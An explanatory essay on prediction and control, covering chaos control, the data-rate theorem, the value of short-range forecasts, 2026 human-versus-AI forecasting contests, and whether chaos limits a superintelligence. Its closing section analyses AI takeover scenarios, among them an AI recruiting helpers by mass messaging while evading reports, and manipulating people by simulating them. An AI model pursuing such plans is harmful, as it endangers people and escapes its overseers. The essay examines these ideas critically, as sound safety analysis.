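Without corrections, an error of 1 mm becomes nearly 10 km after ten steps. Suppose the controller measures *x* at every step, to within 1 mm, and sets *u* to −5 times the measurement. The next *x* is then five times the measurement error, so it is at most 5 mm. The same limit holds after a million steps, although the controller predicts only one step ahead.

### Controlling chaos

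*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to hold a chaotic system in a regular cycle by making tiny changes to one parameter, such as a voltage. Chaotic motion typically passes close to infinitely many periodic orbits, which are paths that repeat exactly, and the method keeps the system on one of them. These orbits are unstable, so the system soon leaves any orbit it comes near. But because each orbit is already a possible motion of the system, small adjustments are enough to keep the system on it.

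The fish-pond law of Frigg and colleagues has a simple orbit of this kind. A population of exactly 0.75 stays at 0.75, but any deviation roughly doubles each week and changes sign. From 0.76, the population goes to 0.73, 0.79, 0.67, 0.89 and then 0.39. Suppose that the pond's keeper can slightly alter the growth factor *a*, which is normally 4, by changing the feed. Near 0.75, next week's deviation is about

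$$-2(r-0.75) + 0.1875\,(a-4)$$

The keeper chooses *a* to make this zero. If the population is 0.76, she sets *a* to 4.107, and a week later the population is 0.749. She then measures the population again and makes another small change to *a*.

If she can't change *a* by more than 5%, she can do this only when the population is within about 0.019 of 0.75. That happens in roughly one week in 36, so she may have to wait a year or more to start.

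Most systems have several variables and unknown laws. For these, Ott and colleagues propose the following steps:

1. Record one measurable quantity over time. Its present value, together with its values at fixed delays, stands in for the full state.
2. Note the state whenever the system crosses a chosen surface. A periodic orbit then appears as one point, or a few points, to which the system returns.
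3. Choose the orbit that gives the best performance. From the record, estimate the direction in which deviations from it grow, the factor λ by which they grow per crossing, and the direction in which they shrink.
4. Change the parameter slightly and measure how far the orbit's point moves.
5. Put the parameter back and wait for the system to come near the orbit.
6. Nudge the parameter so that the next crossing has no deviation in the growing direction. The system then approaches the orbit without further help.

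The required nudge is

$$p = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}\cdot\frac{\xi}{g}$$

where ξ is the present deviation in the growing direction and *g* is how far the orbit's point moves in that direction per unit change in the parameter. In the fish pond, λ is −2 and *g* is 1/16, which gives the same nudge of 0.107 at a population of 0.76.

Smaller nudges mean a longer wait. Ott and colleagues tested this on the Hénon map, a standard two-variable chaotic system, and the waiting times roughly followed their formula. With the settings they used, the formula implies that making the largest allowed nudge ten times smaller makes the average wait about 15 times longer. The method still works when noise stays below a certain level. An occasional larger disturbance throws the system off the orbit, and it wanders chaotically until it comes close again.

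A controller can shorten the wait by steering the system towards the orbit, a method the review article *The control of chaos* calls targeting. NASA did something similar in the early 1980s, when it used small engine burns and several passes of the Moon to send the satellite ISEE-3 on to a comet. Targeting needs a longer forecast than holding an orbit, because the controller has to predict where a small push will lead several steps later.

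In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott and Spano (1995) point out that the sensitivity that prevents long-range prediction of a chaotic system also makes it possible to control the system with tiny disturbances. The controller can choose which of several orbits to hold it to, whereas a system that already follows a stable cycle barely responds to tiny disturbances.

Later in 1990, physicists used the method in the laboratory to control a metal ribbon that moved chaotically in a changing magnetic field. They had no equations for the ribbon's motion, but they held it to two different cycles and switched between them at will. Garfinkel, Spano and colleagues (1992), in *Controlling Cardiac Chaos*, used a drug to make tissue from a rabbit's heart beat irregularly. They then restored periodic beating with electrical stimuli, which they timed by analysing the chaos as it developed.

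Fibrillation is much harder to control in a whole heart, where chaotic waves travel across the muscle and one well-timed stimulus at one place may not be enough. *Chaos Control*, a page from a Max Planck research group, explains that clinics still have no better strategy for stopping fibrillation than high-energy shocks, which are painful and damage tissue. The 1990 method also needs changes for systems without friction. According to *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos*, deviations in these systems often lack the separate growing and shrinking directions that the original method uses.

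### A pendulum that balances without feedback

A machine can sometimes stabilise a system without observing it. A rigid pendulum standing upside down normally falls over at the slightest disturbance, but it stays up if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained why in 1951.

At the top of each stroke the pivot accelerates downwards, which turns a leaning rod back towards the vertical. At the bottom it accelerates upwards, which tips the rod further over. But the shaking also makes the rod lean slightly more at the top of the stroke than at the bottom. This makes the righting push a little stronger than the tipping one, and over many strokes the difference can outweigh gravity. For a weight on a light rod of length *l*, with a pivot that moves a small distance *a* either way at angular frequency ω, the upright position is stable if

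$$a^2\omega^2 > 2gl$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A 10 cm rod whose pivot moves 1 cm either way needs about 22 shakes per second.

The motor follows an open-loop plan, since it shakes the same way whatever the rod does. Nobody has to forecast the disturbances, because the shaking changes the system so that a small lean no longer grows.

### How much information control needs

Where a controller does rely on feedback, the data-rate theorem gives the least information it needs. Control theorists worked the theorem out around the turn of the century, and Girish Nair and Robin Evans published a general version in 2004, as did Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter. Suppose that a sensor sends the controller an average of *R* bits per step. In a linear system, the controller can keep the state within bounds only if

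$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i|>1} \log_2|\lambda_i|$$

where the λᵢ are the factors by which deviations in different directions grow at each step. The rule *x* → 5*x* + *u* has one such factor, 5, so the minimum is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits per step.

To see why, suppose the controller knows only that *x* lies in an interval of width *w*. From a two-bit message, it can learn which quarter of the interval contains *x*. The next step stretches that quarter to 5*w*/4. The controller can move the interval by choosing *u*, but can't make it narrower, so its uncertainty grows by 25% at every step. With three bits, it can learn which eighth contains *x*, and the interval shrinks to 5*w*/8. Sending two bits, two bits and then three bits averages 2.33 bits per step, which is just enough, because over three steps the messages narrow the interval by a factor of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 and the motion stretches it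 by a factor of 125.

The rate has to exceed the minimum if there are also small disturbances. Suppose these move the object by up to 1 mm either way, which adds 2 mm to the interval at each step. With three bits per step, the interval's width settles at 5.3 mm. If each message could distinguish only five parts, the narrowing would cancel the stretching, and the interval would keep growing by 2 mm per step.

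A forecaster who can't act loses information at this rate, as she loses one bit per step in the doubling map. To forecast 100 steps ahead, she would need 232 bits at the start. A controller needs slightly more than 232 bits over the same 100 steps, but an ordinary sensor can supply them because it has to deliver only two or three per step.

### When short-range forecasts are enough

In these examples, corrections cost nothing. In practice, they usually cost something, and sudden ones often cost more than gradual ones. This seems a good reason to want long-range forecasts. The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen examined this argument with a mathematical model in *Prediction* (2021).

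In each period, the decision-maker in their model chooses a number *X*, such as a factory's output. The best choice, θ, depends on outside conditions and changes from period to period. Her loss in each period is

$$\tfrac12(X_{\text{new}}-\theta)^2 + \tfrac12\alpha\,(X_{\text{new}}-X_{\text{old}})^2$$

where α sets the cost of adjusting. Because this cost depends on the square of the change, one change of 10 units costs ten times as much as ten changes of 1 unit. The assumption favours long-range forecasts, which give her time to adjust gradually.

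At the end of every period, she gets new forecasts for all future periods. Their accuracy depends only on the lead time. She gets one forecast of an event when it is four periods away, another when it is three periods away, and so on, and she combines them. Millner and Heyen assume that the values of θ in different periods are independent, so a forecast for one period contains no information about any other. This lets them vary the accuracy at each lead time separately.

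Her best new setting is a weighted average of the old setting and the best settings she expects for each period from now on. An α of 3 is high enough that her choices vary less than a tenth as much as θ does. With that α and a discount factor of 0.95, the old setting gets a weight of 58%, the expected best setting for the current period gets 19%, and the next period's gets 11%. The weight falls by nearly half with each further period and is less than 0.1% ten periods ahead.

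To compare lead times, Millner and Heyen give a decision maker a fixed total amount of forecast precision (one divided by the variance of the forecast error) to divide among them. In a 2018 draft of *Prediction*, she puts most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead. She puts very little into lead times beyond ten periods, even when adjustment is very costly and the distant future is much more uncertain than the near future. As distant events get closer, accurate short-range forecasts can correct the errors in earlier ones.

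The draft concludes that short-run predictability is "often" more valuable than long-run predictability. The published abstract claims only that it "can be much more important", which is easier to defend because a model can't show how many real decisions resemble it.

The result can reverse if the forecasts add very little to what the decision-maker already knows, because weak short-range forecasts can't replace long-range ones. If her uncertainty also rises steeply enough with lead time to outweigh her discounting, a small gain in precision is worth more the further ahead it applies. Millner and Heyen show this shift towards longer lead times when her existing knowledge of the present is 50 times as precise as all the forecasts together, a ratio they consider unrealistic.

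Long-range forecasts also matter more when the agent can't adjust later. The American Economic Association's summary *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it two months later. A perfect forecast of August's weather is therefore little use to them if it arrives in July.

*Valuing predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017) applied an earlier version of the model to forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks. Between 1970 and 2015, errors fell most at long lead times. But for a relief organisation that can move its supplies fairly cheaply (α of 1 or less), much of the added value came from smaller improvements at short lead times. Improvements beyond 48 hours mattered only when α was above about 4, and even then those beyond 96 hours contributed less than 15% of the gain.

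This model suits an organisation moving lorries better than a city deciding whether to evacuate. It assumes that the same misjudgement is equally bad wherever the hurricane is, and that plans can always be changed late at some cost. But if a city needs two days to evacuate, even a perfect 12-hour forecast comes too late.

Millner and Heyen also retell a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. His colleagues found that their forecasts for the following month were no better than chance, and asked to stop making them. The reply was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

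### Plans that need less foresight

An agent can also reduce how much it needs to predict by avoiding situations where errors grow quickly. A pilot who flies around a thunderstorm doesn't have to predict the air currents inside it. Another way is to change the environment, as the motor does with Kapitza's pendulum. A grower with a heated greenhouse can pay less attention to frost forecasts.

Safety margins are another way to do without an accurate forecast. An engineer doesn't have to predict who will use a lift if its cables are several times stronger than a full load requires. But the extra steel costs money, and the engineer still needs a rough estimate of the heaviest possible load.

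Keeping options open lets an agent decide after more information has arrived. Suppose a growing town has a 50% chance of needing a new reservoir in ten years. Building it now costs 100 million pounds. Reserving the site costs 10 million, and the town can build later for 100 million if it needs to. The second plan costs 60 million on average, without any better forecast of the town's growth. It works only if the town notices the growing demand early enough to finish the reservoir in time.

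Planners who face deep uncertainty often combine robust and adaptive planning. A robust plan gives acceptable results in every future the planner takes seriously, even if it isn't the best plan for any of them. An adaptive plan specifies in advance what to monitor and which observations will trigger a change. For example, the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for protecting London from floods sets out several possible sequences of works, including higher walls and a new barrier, instead of depending on a single forecast of sea level. The Environment Agency monitors the sea level and other indicators to decide which works to build and when. The planners still need to forecast far enough ahead to design and build a barrier, which can take decades.

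### From von Neumann to weather control

John von Neumann is said to have claimed that we shall predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. He was talking about the weather, though the saying now appears in arguments about superintelligence. The usual source is the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recalled in *Infinite in All Directions* (1988) a talk von Neumann gave in Princeton around 1950, so the wording comes from a memory almost forty years old. The ambition does seem to have been von Neumann's own. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he expected people to change the climate deliberately, for instance by darkening ice so that it absorbed more sunlight.

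Early attempts to control storms had little success. From 1962 to 1983, the United States government's Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding their clouds with silver iodide. Some seeded hurricanes weakened, but researchers later found that unseeded ones often changed in the same way. To tell whether an intervention has worked, a controller needs either a good forecast of what would have happened without it or many comparable cases.

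In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed steering the weather with many small, calculated disturbances. In computer simulations, he and his colleagues then found changes to a hurricane's starting state that would move the storm away from land. The temperature changes were small but extended over a huge volume of air, so making them in the real atmosphere would take an enormous amount of energy.

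Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun (2022) tested feedback on Lorenz's three-equation system, whose state circles in one of two lobes and switches between them at irregular times. They repeatedly ran a set of short forecasts from slightly different starting states. When some of the forecasts switched lobes, they nudged the system towards those that didn't. Small nudges were enough to keep it in one lobe. This shows that feedback can work in a system with three variables. In the atmosphere, however, errors grow in a vast number of directions, and under the data-rate theorem the information needed for control is the sum of what each direction requires.

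The horizon formula for chaos also sets a minimum size for a useful nudge. A nudge's effect grows at the same rate as a forecast error, so it reaches the intended size before the forecast fails only if the nudge is larger than the initial error. A tiny disturbance might alter a later storm, but using it to steer the storm would require measuring the atmosphere even more finely.

### Where feedback fails

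Delay makes feedback less effective. In the rule *x* → 5*x* + *u*, a 1 mm measurement error leads to a deviation of at most 5 mm if the correction takes effect at once, but the deviation can reach 625 mm if the correction takes effect three steps late. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, adapted the method of Ott and colleagues to systems that move too fast for the controller. Their controller calculates each nudge one or more cycles before applying it, so it has to forecast across the delay.

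Weak actuators (the devices that carry out the corrections) also limit control. Suppose the controller can shift the object by at most 40 mm per step. A deviation of 10 mm would grow to 50 mm by the next step, so the largest correction only brings it back to 10 mm. A deviation of 11 mm would grow to 55 mm, and the correction leaves 15 mm. The deviation then grows to 35 mm and 135 mm over the next two steps, and the controller can never bring the object back, even with perfect measurements.

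Feedback also can't correct a problem that doesn't show up in any measurement. If a bridge cable is corroding inside its sheath and inspectors check only the outside, inspecting more often won't help. The inspectors need a sensor that can detect corrosion inside the sheath, or the bridge needs a large enough safety margin to survive it.

Opponents are less of a problem for feedback than for forecasting, as long as their strength is limited. The 5.3 mm interval holds whenever no disturbance exceeds 1 mm, even if an opponent chooses the disturbances to do the most harm. But an opponent who can push harder, block the sensor's messages or send false ones can defeat the controller.

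Finally, feedback can't undo an irreversible step. The town that reserved a site for its reservoir can wait to see how fast it grows. If it sells the land for housing, it may learn a few years later that it needs the reservoir and have nowhere to build it.

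## How far ahead people and AI systems forecast world events

A town that sells the land it had reserved for a reservoir relies on a forecast of its growth that it can't correct later. Since the 1980s, psychologists have measured the accuracy of forecasts of human affairs by asking people for probabilities and scoring them once the outcome is known. AI systems now compete in the same forecasting contests as people.

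### The Brier score

In the summer of 2026, an AI system built by the London company Mantic gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, which he went on to win. The consensus of forecasters was roughly 30%, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026).

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Mantic's forecast scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 and the consensus scores 0.49. If De La Espriella had lost, the scores would have been 0.16 and 0.09, and the consensus would have done better. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25 either way, which beats both of the actual forecasts. A single question therefore shows very little, and researchers average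 the score over *n* questions:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast and *o* is the outcome. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Her 80% forecasts will then have an average score of 0.16, and her 93% forecasts will average about 0.065. Some studies also add the squared error on "no", which doubles every score. The figures below are all given without this doubling.

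### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that these experts did little better than chance and worse than simple extrapolations of recent trends. Experts who interpreted everything through one big theory did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own field. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock wrote that accuracy in this study fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

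Tetlock's next project gave a more encouraging result, but for much shorter-range forecasts. From 2011, American intelligence agencies sponsored a tournament in which research teams forecast the same geopolitical events, from a few weeks to about a year ahead. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the volunteers made on 199 events over two years. The volunteers knew more about politics than the general public, and those who forecast well tended to keep doing so.

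The Good Judgment Project put the top 2% of its forecasters into separate teams and called them superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years running, although many could have been expected to slip back the next year as their luck changed. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the tournament worked. According to a companion post by AI Impacts, a forecaster in the middle of the field scored about as well as someone making well-calibrated forecasts of 80%, and the best superforecasters scored like someone making well-calibrated forecasts of 93%.

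Superforecasters could also tell apart events that would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This is the clearest sign in these studies that some people can forecast further ahead than others. But it only compares the lead times at which the two groups are equally accurate. The forecast horizon, beyond which forecasters do no better than a baseline, may lie well beyond 300 days for both groups, and questions of up to a year can't locate it.

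### Five to twenty-five years ahead

Some things change so slowly that forecasts of them might stay useful for decades. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters had estimated the chance that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

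*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports results as AUC, the probability that a forecaster gave a higher chance to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On nuclear proliferation 25 years ahead, specialists reached 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Forecasters did worse on borders, where even five-year forecasts reached only 0.86, though no border forecast fell below 0.75. The specialists' advantage on proliferation grew with lead time, but they had no advantage on borders.

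These scores are high for forecasts that far ahead, but the AUC measures only how well a forecaster ranks the cases. If two countries out of 100 build a bomb, a forecaster who gave those two a 60% chance and all the others 50% has a perfect AUC of 1. Her Brier score is 0.25, much worse than the 0.02 she would have got by giving every country 0%. Ranking can also be easy when most of the cases are obvious. In 1988, for example, it took little expertise to judge that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a bomb. The follow-up attributes the high scores to a mix of easy questions and unusually good forecasters.

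The study shows that forecasters can have some skill 25 years ahead on slow-moving questions. This is compatible with Tetlock's earlier finding that accuracy on a broader set of questions was near chance at five years. However, the study has few independent tests, because one upheaval, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, can change many borders at once, and forecasters who predicted it would score well on all of them.

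Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that most past forecasts of ten years or more are hard to score, because many are too vague to judge and, for others, the agency that measured the relevant quantity may have stopped doing so reliably. Better-designed forecasts are only starting to resolve. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers, and the two groups were about equally accurate on them, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

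### AI forecasters in 2026

In 2023, GPT-4's forecasts in a public tournament were not significantly better than answering 50% on every question. AI systems have since caught up with very good human forecasters on short-term questions.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular tournaments for AI programs, called bots, and compares the ten best with ten professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 round, 111 bots from outside developers and 62 run by Metaculus competed on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. It then combined each side's answers into a team forecast. The head-to-head score compares the probabilities the two teams gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the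 actual outcome about four-fifths of the probability the professionals did.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The professionals' lead in both 2026 rounds was too small to distinguish from chance, but this does not show that the teams are equal. The spring estimate had a 95% confidence interval of −4.9 to 2.4. If results kept varying as much between questions, Metaculus would need about 830 questions, rather than 99, to distinguish a gap of 1.3 from zero. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

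ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic and financial statistics, and market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. That spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) had put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at 0.039 and the best AI's at 0.059, where lower is better.

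The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of the newer questions that AI systems answer. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human mark by luck. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a reason to look for faults, but the objection is sound.

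### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus holds three of these four-month tournaments a year and releases about four new questions a week. Forecasters can update their answers, and their scores are averaged over time, so they rank higher if they get close to the right answer early and stay there. Bots can compete, but only humans can share the $5,000 prize pool (Metaculus, 2026).

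Hundreds of people and bots entered the summer contest, which included questions on the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship's passengers. The winner was laertes, a bot that Jeffrey Liang of Texas built in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The AI system Mantic came second, humans came third and fourth, and another AI system came fifth.

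The margin was modest and the rankings were unstable. On 20 August, about two weeks before the end, laertes had 661 points and the best human had 621, according to the leaderboard in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Mantic was then fifth with 533, so a few late results were enough to lift it three places. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts a typical Cup at about fifty questions and stresses the role of luck. Humans took the top two places in the spring Cup. The entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The win is therefore good evidence that AI systems are among the leaders on questions that run this long, but weak evidence that they have passed the best people.

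### Copied prices and leaked answers

A system can score well on ForecastBench's market questions without having any information that other forecasters lack, because it is given the current market price and can repeat it. *The copier line* calculated that this would earn 70.9 on the benchmark's scale, where, as Epoch AI explains, 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly lower. Cassi's best entry scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, but neither lead over the market price remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of entries tested.

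*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, found that general-purpose language models added almost nothing to the price across 25 rounds, and larger models did no better. Superforecasters added far more in the one human round available. Trading profits are better evidence that a forecaster isn't just copying the market, since repeating the price earns nothing. One developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the most successful traders in any market will include some who were lucky.

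In back-tests, a model "forecasts" events that have already happened, so the answer may be in its training data, or the model may find it through a search engine that gives a later article the wrong date. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) lists several claims of superhuman accuracy that rest on back-tests. Researchers can reduce the risk of leaked answers by giving the model only a stored copy of the web from the day of the question. They also need a model whose training ended before the answer was known, and such models are harder to find for longer lead times. To back-test a ten-year forecast made in 2015, they would need a capable model trained on nothing written since.

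### Information, calibration and horizon

An AI system's average score can improve for reasons that have little to do with seeing further ahead, such as better calibration. If a forecaster says 70% about events that happen 90% of the time, her Brier score on them is 0.13. Saying 90% instead improves it to 0.09, although she has learned nothing about any particular event. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a back-test on 177 Metaculus questions in which a language model scored 0.100 and the human crowd scored 0.095. After a statistical correction that rescaled its probabilities, the model scored 0.093 and appeared to beat the crowd, but nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts.

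More information lets a forecaster separate cases that had looked alike. Suppose she gives each of a hundred candidates a 50% chance, then sees polls that split them into fifty with an 80% chance and fifty with a 20% chance. Her expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.16. Much of the work on AI forecasters seems to aim at this. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones and searches for recent news on each, and Mantic buys paywalled data that ordinary models can't reach.

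Recent information may help only with near-term forecasts. This week's poll is very helpful for forecasting next week's election but useless for one in 2036. A bot that reads every news story within minutes could therefore beat all human forecasters in a four-month contest with frequent updates and still have the same forecast horizon as they do. To show that an AI system has a longer horizon, researchers would have to score forecasts separately at each lead time, against a baseline such as the historical frequency of similar events, and find that the system's skill persists at longer lead times than people's does.

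Published results can't yet show how far ahead people and AI systems can forecast world events. Metaculus breaks its scores down by question type, not lead time, and no question in its spring tournament could cover events more than about five months ahead. AI systems join ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after submitting their forecasts, when only short-range questions have resolved. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this.

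The same results don't show how much headroom there is between the best human forecasts and the best possible ones. If people and AI systems score about equally, both may be near the limit, or both may lack the same facts, as the teams predicting children's lives from survey data probably did. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The present tie is consistent with that prediction, but also with an AI lead a year from now. If AI systems clearly beat new forecasts from the best human teams on hundreds of questions about events two or five years ahead, and nobody knew the answers when the questions were asked, that would show there was substantial headroom at those lead times. A tie on those questions would be harder to interpret.

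Evidence about how well AI systems forecast years ahead will always be about old systems. If today's AI forecasters answer a set of five-year questions this month, their scores will arrive at the end of 2031.

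## Whether chaos caps what a superintelligence could do

Forecasting contests can only score forecasters that already exist. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) looked to chaos theory for limits that would also apply to any future AI system. Their essay introduced an investigation that also included Heninger's pinball calculation.

Headroom above human intelligence at a task can be small for two reasons. People may already do the task almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or it may be so hard that no agent could do it well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives pinball as an example of such a hard task, and chess as an example of a game with plenty of headroom. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997.

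### The argument from chaos

By a superintelligence, Heninger and Johnson mean an agent with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or as much computing power, memory and bandwidth as it likes, that still obeys the laws of physics. Because the definition is so strong, any limit on this agent also applies to every less capable one. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some systems that people care about are chaotic, so small uncertainties about them grow exponentially.
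2. No agent can remove all the uncertainty about such a system.
3. Every agent's detailed forecasts of the system therefore fail after a limited time.
4. Without better forecasts to plan with, extra intelligence brings diminishing returns there.

Mathematicians can prove that simple models are chaotic, including the idealised pinball table. The evidence is weaker for messier systems. AI Impacts thinks food webs and markets are probably chaotic to some extent, but says this is hard to prove. Chaos can be too slow to matter. The churning of rock inside the Earth may be chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is probably at least 100,000 years, so this chaos doesn't limit earthquake forecasts on human timescales. Earthquakes are hard to predict for other reasons, such as the difficulty of measuring what is happening inside a fault.

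Some uncertainty always remains because instruments have finite precision, computers round their results, outside forces disturb the system, and heat and quantum effects add noise. Heninger and Johnson give nine significant digits as the most precise measurement ever made. That is too low, since physicists have compared optical clocks to about 18 digits, but the correction makes little difference to their argument. The horizon formula gives a forecast of about 21 Lyapunov times for a starting state known to nine digits, and about 41 for one known to 18.

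The failure of detailed forecasts follows from these two premises. The claim that intelligence has diminishing returns is an inference that goes beyond the mathematics, because the horizon formula shows diminishing returns to precision and has no term for intelligence. Weather forecasting fits the inference fairly well, since its useful range has grown at a steady rate and Heninger and Johnson guess that this took exponentially more computing power. But a more intelligent agent might also find a way to control the system, or to reach its goal without predicting it.

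Heninger and Johnson concede that an agent can still predict the long-run statistics of simple chaotic systems, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. They add that in other chaotic systems, the statistics may drift unpredictably, or the system may settle into quite different kinds of behaviour depending on exactly how it started. Even then, some regularities can survive, such as the energy spectrum of a turbulent fluid. They conclude that intelligence becomes "much less useful" in chaotic systems, but not useless.

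### Plots that depend on a long chain of events

AI Impacts applied the argument to several claims about dangerous AI, and offered the result as a starting point for discussion rather than a list of conclusions. One target was a kind of story in which an AI sealed off from the world says something that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice in her next conversation. This starts a sequence of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with microscopic factories that can kill everyone.

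AI Impacts calls such a plan ridiculous because the chain must pass through something chaotic at some point. Nobody has proved this for a real chain of conversations, but the inference is strong. Once the AI has spoken, it can't observe or correct anything, so it is following an open-loop plan that depends on events in many people's lives.

The objection doesn't apply to cruder plans. Suppose an AI messages 500 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing what it wants. The AI can't predict who will, but the chance that at least one does is 99.3%. Its main problem would be that any of the other 495 or so might report it. An AI that stays in contact with its helpers can also notice when something goes wrong and try again. AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's concerns about AI depend on the tone-of-voice story.

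### Copying a brain

Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. AI Impacts estimates that the Lyapunov time is less than a second in most cases. It concludes that wherever a brain is behaving chaotically, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second.

One second is probably too short, because a forecast can last for several Lyapunov times. If the Lyapunov time is half a second and the copy's initial error is a millionth of what an observer would tolerate, the copy matches the original for about seven seconds. This barely changes the conclusion, because nobody could use such a copy to find out what a person will do next week.

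It is unclear how much chaos in the brain affects behaviour. Recordings of whole-brain electrical activity are unpredictable, but researchers can rarely tell whether the cause is chaos or noise. Heninger and Johnson say only that chaos "likely" makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. Other aspects are clearly predictable. People remember their own names for decades, so at least some information in the brain survives any chaos there. AI Impacts notes that people can often predict someone else by imagining themselves in that person's place, because their brains work in similar ways.

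AI Impacts draws a further conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever a human mind can. Researchers have used brain emulation to estimate how much computing power AGI might need. Their estimates run from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations per second, depending largely on how much detail the emulation must include, with models of neurons at the low end and models of the random motion of molecules at the high end. If chaos amplifies uncertainty at every scale from atoms upwards, no level of detail can safely be left out, and a faithful emulation may be impossible. Heninger and Johnson suggest that people who expected emulation to work should then give more weight to the possibility that AGI is extremely hard to build.

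This last step is weak. A climate model produces realistic storms on the wrong dates, and a copied brain could likewise think as well as the original without making the same choices. Critics add that if thinking needs unpredictable variation, a random number generator could supply it. A possible answer from Heninger and Johnson is that a simple generator might not be enough if the small-scale behaviour keeps changing its character. But nobody has shown that intelligence depends on such behaviour. Emulation is also only one way to build AGI, so proof that it is impossible would be little evidence against the others.

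### Manipulation by simulation

A superintelligence that could emulate a person might try thousands of messages on the copy, then send the real person whichever worked best. AI Impacts argues that chaos would rule this out. Carefully altered pictures can reliably fool some image-recognition programs, and AI Impacts also thinks people are less likely to have this weakness if nobody can predict exactly how a person will respond.

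It infers from this that humans may be harder to manipulate than many people assume, and considers it plausible that the ceiling on persuasion is fairly low. It proposes checking this against the most effective brainwashing people have managed to do to each other, but does not do so.

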